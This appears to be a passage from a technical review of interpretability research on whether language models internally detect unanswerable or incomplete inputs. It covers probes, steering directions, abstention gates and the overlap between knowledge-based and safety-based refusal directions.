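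*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied five reasoning models on the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, gave that reply to 17% of the unanswerable problems. For 28% it gave an answer based on invented details, and for the other 55% it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

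The researchers interrupted the failed responses at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the unfinished responses, this could get the model to say "I don't know". The model could often explain the problem's flaw too, but only after being asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. The researchers interrupted only responses to unanswerable problems, so the test doesn't show how often the model would say "I don't know" if interrupted in the same way on an answerable one.

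They also trained probes on activations from throughout the reasoning. Accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then, however, a model may have written that something is missing, and the probe could be detecting that statement. Comparing the probe with a classifier given the same text would help test this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for a different task, predicting, before a model stated its answer, whether the answer would be correct. A probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a word-count classifier, but the probe did not beat every text-based classifier.

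Liu and colleagues used their probe to build a remedy that requires no further training. At natural breaks in the model's reasoning, such as the word "wait", the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a message saying that information may be missing and that the model must not make assumptions. It also encourages the model to finish early. The table shows the effect.

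| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Solved answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Much of the improvement came from the message. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen abstained on only 44% of the unanswerable problems and invented answers more often than before. The probe also helped, since abstention reached only 42% when the system instead inserted the message after the model's own intermediate answer was "I don't know". The main comparisons don't include inserting the message into every response, so it is unclear how much the probe protects accuracy by leaving the message out of answerable problems.

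### Six models and six datasets

Kamiński and colleagues avoided the problem of reading the model's own reasoning by recording activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested six recent models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on three pairs of datasets:

- In SUM (the altered competition problems) and UMWP, maths problems lack information or are otherwise flawed.
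- In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions draw on several paragraphs, and the unanswerable version replaces a needed paragraph with a similar one.
- In SelfAware and KUQ, the unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer.

The probes performed very well on new items from the same dataset, with scores averaging 0.94 to 0.98 across datasets, depending on the model. Shuffling the training labels reduced the scores to chance. The researchers then applied each probe unchanged to the other datasets.

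| Probe trained and tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| One maths set, then the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set, then the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The word-count classifier described at the start scored 0.94 on SelfAware. It did equally well on KUQ, and scored 0.89–0.91 when trained on one of the two and tested on the other, so a probe could separate the classes in these datasets by style alone. The classifier failed on the matched pairs, scoring 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM. The SUM score is probably below chance because the two versions of a problem share most of their words but have opposite labels. If one version is in the training data, a word-count classifier tends to give the other the same label, which is wrong. The probes faced the same difficulty, which makes their high scores on these sets more convincing.

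The transfer from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, at 0.84–0.90, is the best evidence here of a signal for missing information. The same questions appear in both halves of MuSiQue, so a probe can't predict the label from their wording or topic. But the replacement removes a whole paragraph, so a probe could succeed by detecting that no paragraph matches one part of the question, which is easier than noticing that a relevant paragraph lacks one fact. The maths sets don't isolate missing facts either, since they also contain problems with impossible conditions.

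The near-chance transfer from SelfAware to SUM may mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem is incomplete". To check this, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of each vector that word counts could predict and retrained the probes. The SelfAware probes then scored 0.77–0.80 on SUM in three of the six models but stayed at 0.53–0.63 in the other three. In the three models that improved, the original probes had apparently failed because they had learned the style of the questions. The researchers leave open whether models represent the two cases separately.

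How well probes transferred between maths problems and passages depended heavily on the layer. With one choice of layer, scores between the maths sets and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Using two more datasets to select the layer changed the choice in three of the models and widened the range to 0.38–0.94. Scores between the maths sets and MuSiQue ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so some probes ranked most pairs in the wrong order. There is little sign of one stable signal for every kind of insufficient input.

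### Probes in conversation

An input can start out incomplete and become complete during a conversation. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The model can't work out that she raises $108 until all four facts have appeared.

Probes trained on single questions mostly failed here. In three of the four models tested, they scored 0.20–0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best before. In 74–98% of conversations, they also indicated that the model had enough information before it did, usually one or two turns early.

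New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but much of this came from turn number, a surface cue, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. Among conversations at the same turn, the new probes averaged about 0.80, while a word-count classifier reading only the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations therefore contain information about answerability, but the probes predict it no better than word counts do.

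The researchers then used the probes as a gate to control whether the model could answer. On single questions, the gate raised the rate of correct behavior by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it by 5 to 9 points more than the gate did. The main problem was the gate's threshold. In the two models examined in detail, the gate blocked 94–99% of maths problems and no SQuAD 2.0 questions, although it usually ranked the questions within each dataset better than chance. With Qwen3.5-9B, it blocked 86% of all unanswerable questions and 64% of answerable ones.

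In conversations, the gate made the model ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with the relevant fact. The table shows how often these conversations ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Probe gate | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Gate using the true labels | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
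| Restating all user messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |

The probe gate significantly helped two models, harmed Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. It never beat the simple method of restating what the user had said. A perfect detector would not have changed much, since a gate using the true labels was at most 8 points better. Answering too early did little harm in these conversations. In the muffin example, the model answered $144 before the donation was mentioned, then corrected the answer to $108. In a system that acts on the first answer, the same mistake could do more harm.

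### Changing the activations

None of these probe results shows that the signal affects what the model does. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted the average vector for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

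v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

They calculated this direction for every layer and several positions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable" when added to the activations. The dot product of a new input's vector with this direction gives a score for how unanswerable the input is.

This method did slightly worse than an ordinary probe within a dataset, but it transferred better. For Llama 3, Lavi and colleagues took a direction from MuSiQue and tested it on SQuAD 2.0. Its average F1 for the two classes was 51, compared with 44 for an ordinary probe. When they reset the threshold using labelled SQuAD 2.0 questions, its score rose to 82.5, close to the 82.7 for the direction from SQuAD 2.0 itself. The threshold therefore accounted for nearly all of the loss in transfer. They didn't reset the ordinary probe's threshold, which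 might have improved its score too.

Adding or subtracting the direction had a large effect on behavior. Averaged over models and datasets, the abstention rates were:

| Change to the activations | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Add twice the unit direction | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Subtract twice the unit direction | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction therefore influences whether the model abstains, but this doesn't show that it encodes whether a fact is missing. Strengthening it made the model abstain on nearly every question, including those whose answers were in the passage. The selection method made this result more likely because it favored directions that make the model say "unanswerable".

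### Pairs that differ in one phrase

An average difference between two sets of questions also includes any differences in topic and style. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) reduced this problem in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* by building pairs of prompts from templates. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has a single answer, but without "2006" the question could refer to more than one film. Other pairs replace a real name with a fictional one, or a harmful request with a harmless one.

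They calculated a direction for each of the three causes from 64 pairs and added it to the activations of Qwen3-4B. Directions from matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated datasets did, and random directions had no effect. However, the matched directions were still not selective, because they increased abstention on answerable questions.

The pairs with a missing qualifier most closely resemble inputs with a needed fact deleted, and they gave the weakest evidence of an internal signal. In the middle layers, where the interventions worked best, activations separated clearly between real and fictional names and between harmless and harmful requests, but not between clear and ambiguous questions. This measure compares the difference between the two groups with the variation among all questions, so it could miss a small shift that occurs consistently within each pair.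 Still, the results show that a direction can make a model ask "which one?" even where its activations hardly separate clear questions from ambiguous ones.

The directions for the three causes overlapped slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.09 and 0.19. For two random directions in a model of this size, the similarity would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. The overlap affected the model's answers. Subtracting the safety direction made the model name an invented actress for a fictional film character it had originally said it didn't recognize.

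*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a much larger overlap, with similarities of 0.70–0.79 between the directions for unknown things and unsafe requests. It used 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, keeping only sets in which all six models refused both prompts that called for refusal and answered both controls. The directions may therefore partly reflect the shared decision to refuse. Probes trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts and their controls, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts. The two reasons for refusing became clearly distinct only in the last layers. The paper concludes that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

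### Relying on the image or having enough of it

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) shows that a model's sensitivity to evidence is different from the ability to tell whether that evidence is sufficient. Covering the part of an image that a question was about lowered InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when a random area of the same size was covered. The model clearly relied on the relevant part of the image.

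But the size of the fall predicted whether the question was answerable no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5004. A model can rely heavily on a shop sign when asked what time the shop closes, whether or not the sign gives the hours. The method also found no usable area to cover in 45% of the test examples. These were counted as a fall of zero, which would have weakened any real relationship between the fall and answerability.

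Probes on InstructBLIP's internal representations did little better, at 0.51–0.53. A more complex classifier reached 0.77 on its training data but only 0.51 on new examples, so it had mostly memorized the training set. When the unanswerable examples were limited to images that lacked important information, the best score among the five methods rose only to 0.56. Kim and colleagues tested a single older model, so these results don't rule out a stronger signal in newer vision models. But they show that success with probes on text doesn't guarantee success on images.

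### Does training create the signal?

The evidence suggests that models often have a partial internal signal that information is missing, even before they are trained to abstain. Probes found this signal in ordinary instruction-tuned models, and adding a sentence to the prompt or changing the activations made those models abstain far more often. For inputs where the signal is already strong, training may only need to teach the model to use it in its reply.

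The signal may not come from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, because all the language models discussed here had already been through instruction tuning, which may have included unanswerable questions. Further training may still improve detection. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, one model mentioned the missing information in far more incomplete problems after training, while the other did no better than with a prompt.

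*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* makes the most direct comparison, probing three models before and after refusal tuning. Probe accuracy on the knowledge prompts barely changed, rising from 94.7% to 96.0% for Llama, staying at 96.2% for Qwen and falling from 96.2% to 95.6% for Gemma. This fits the idea that tuning changes how a model uses a signal it already has. However, the test used only prompts that every model had handled correctly both before and after tuning, so it excluded the cases in which tuning had changed a model's behavior. The prompts were also about fictional or unsupported things, not incomplete problems.

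A better experiment would probe the same model before and after each kind of training, using the four versions of each problem described earlier. If training only teaches the model to use an existing signal in its reply, the model should abstain more often on problems without the needed fact, while the probe's accuracy stays the same. If training creates the signal, the probe's accuracy should rise too. In both cases, the probe's score should hardly change when the deleted fact was redundant.

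Showing that the model uses the signal to decide whether to answer would also require an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* demonstrates a suitable technique on a different problem. It copies internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model answers directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the copied states led to the right answer. Researchers could similarly take an intact problem and its incomplete version and swap only the part of the activations along the probe's direction, since copying the whole state might also carry over the missing number. If the model then answered the incomplete version and abstained on the intact one, the direction would be part of how it decides.
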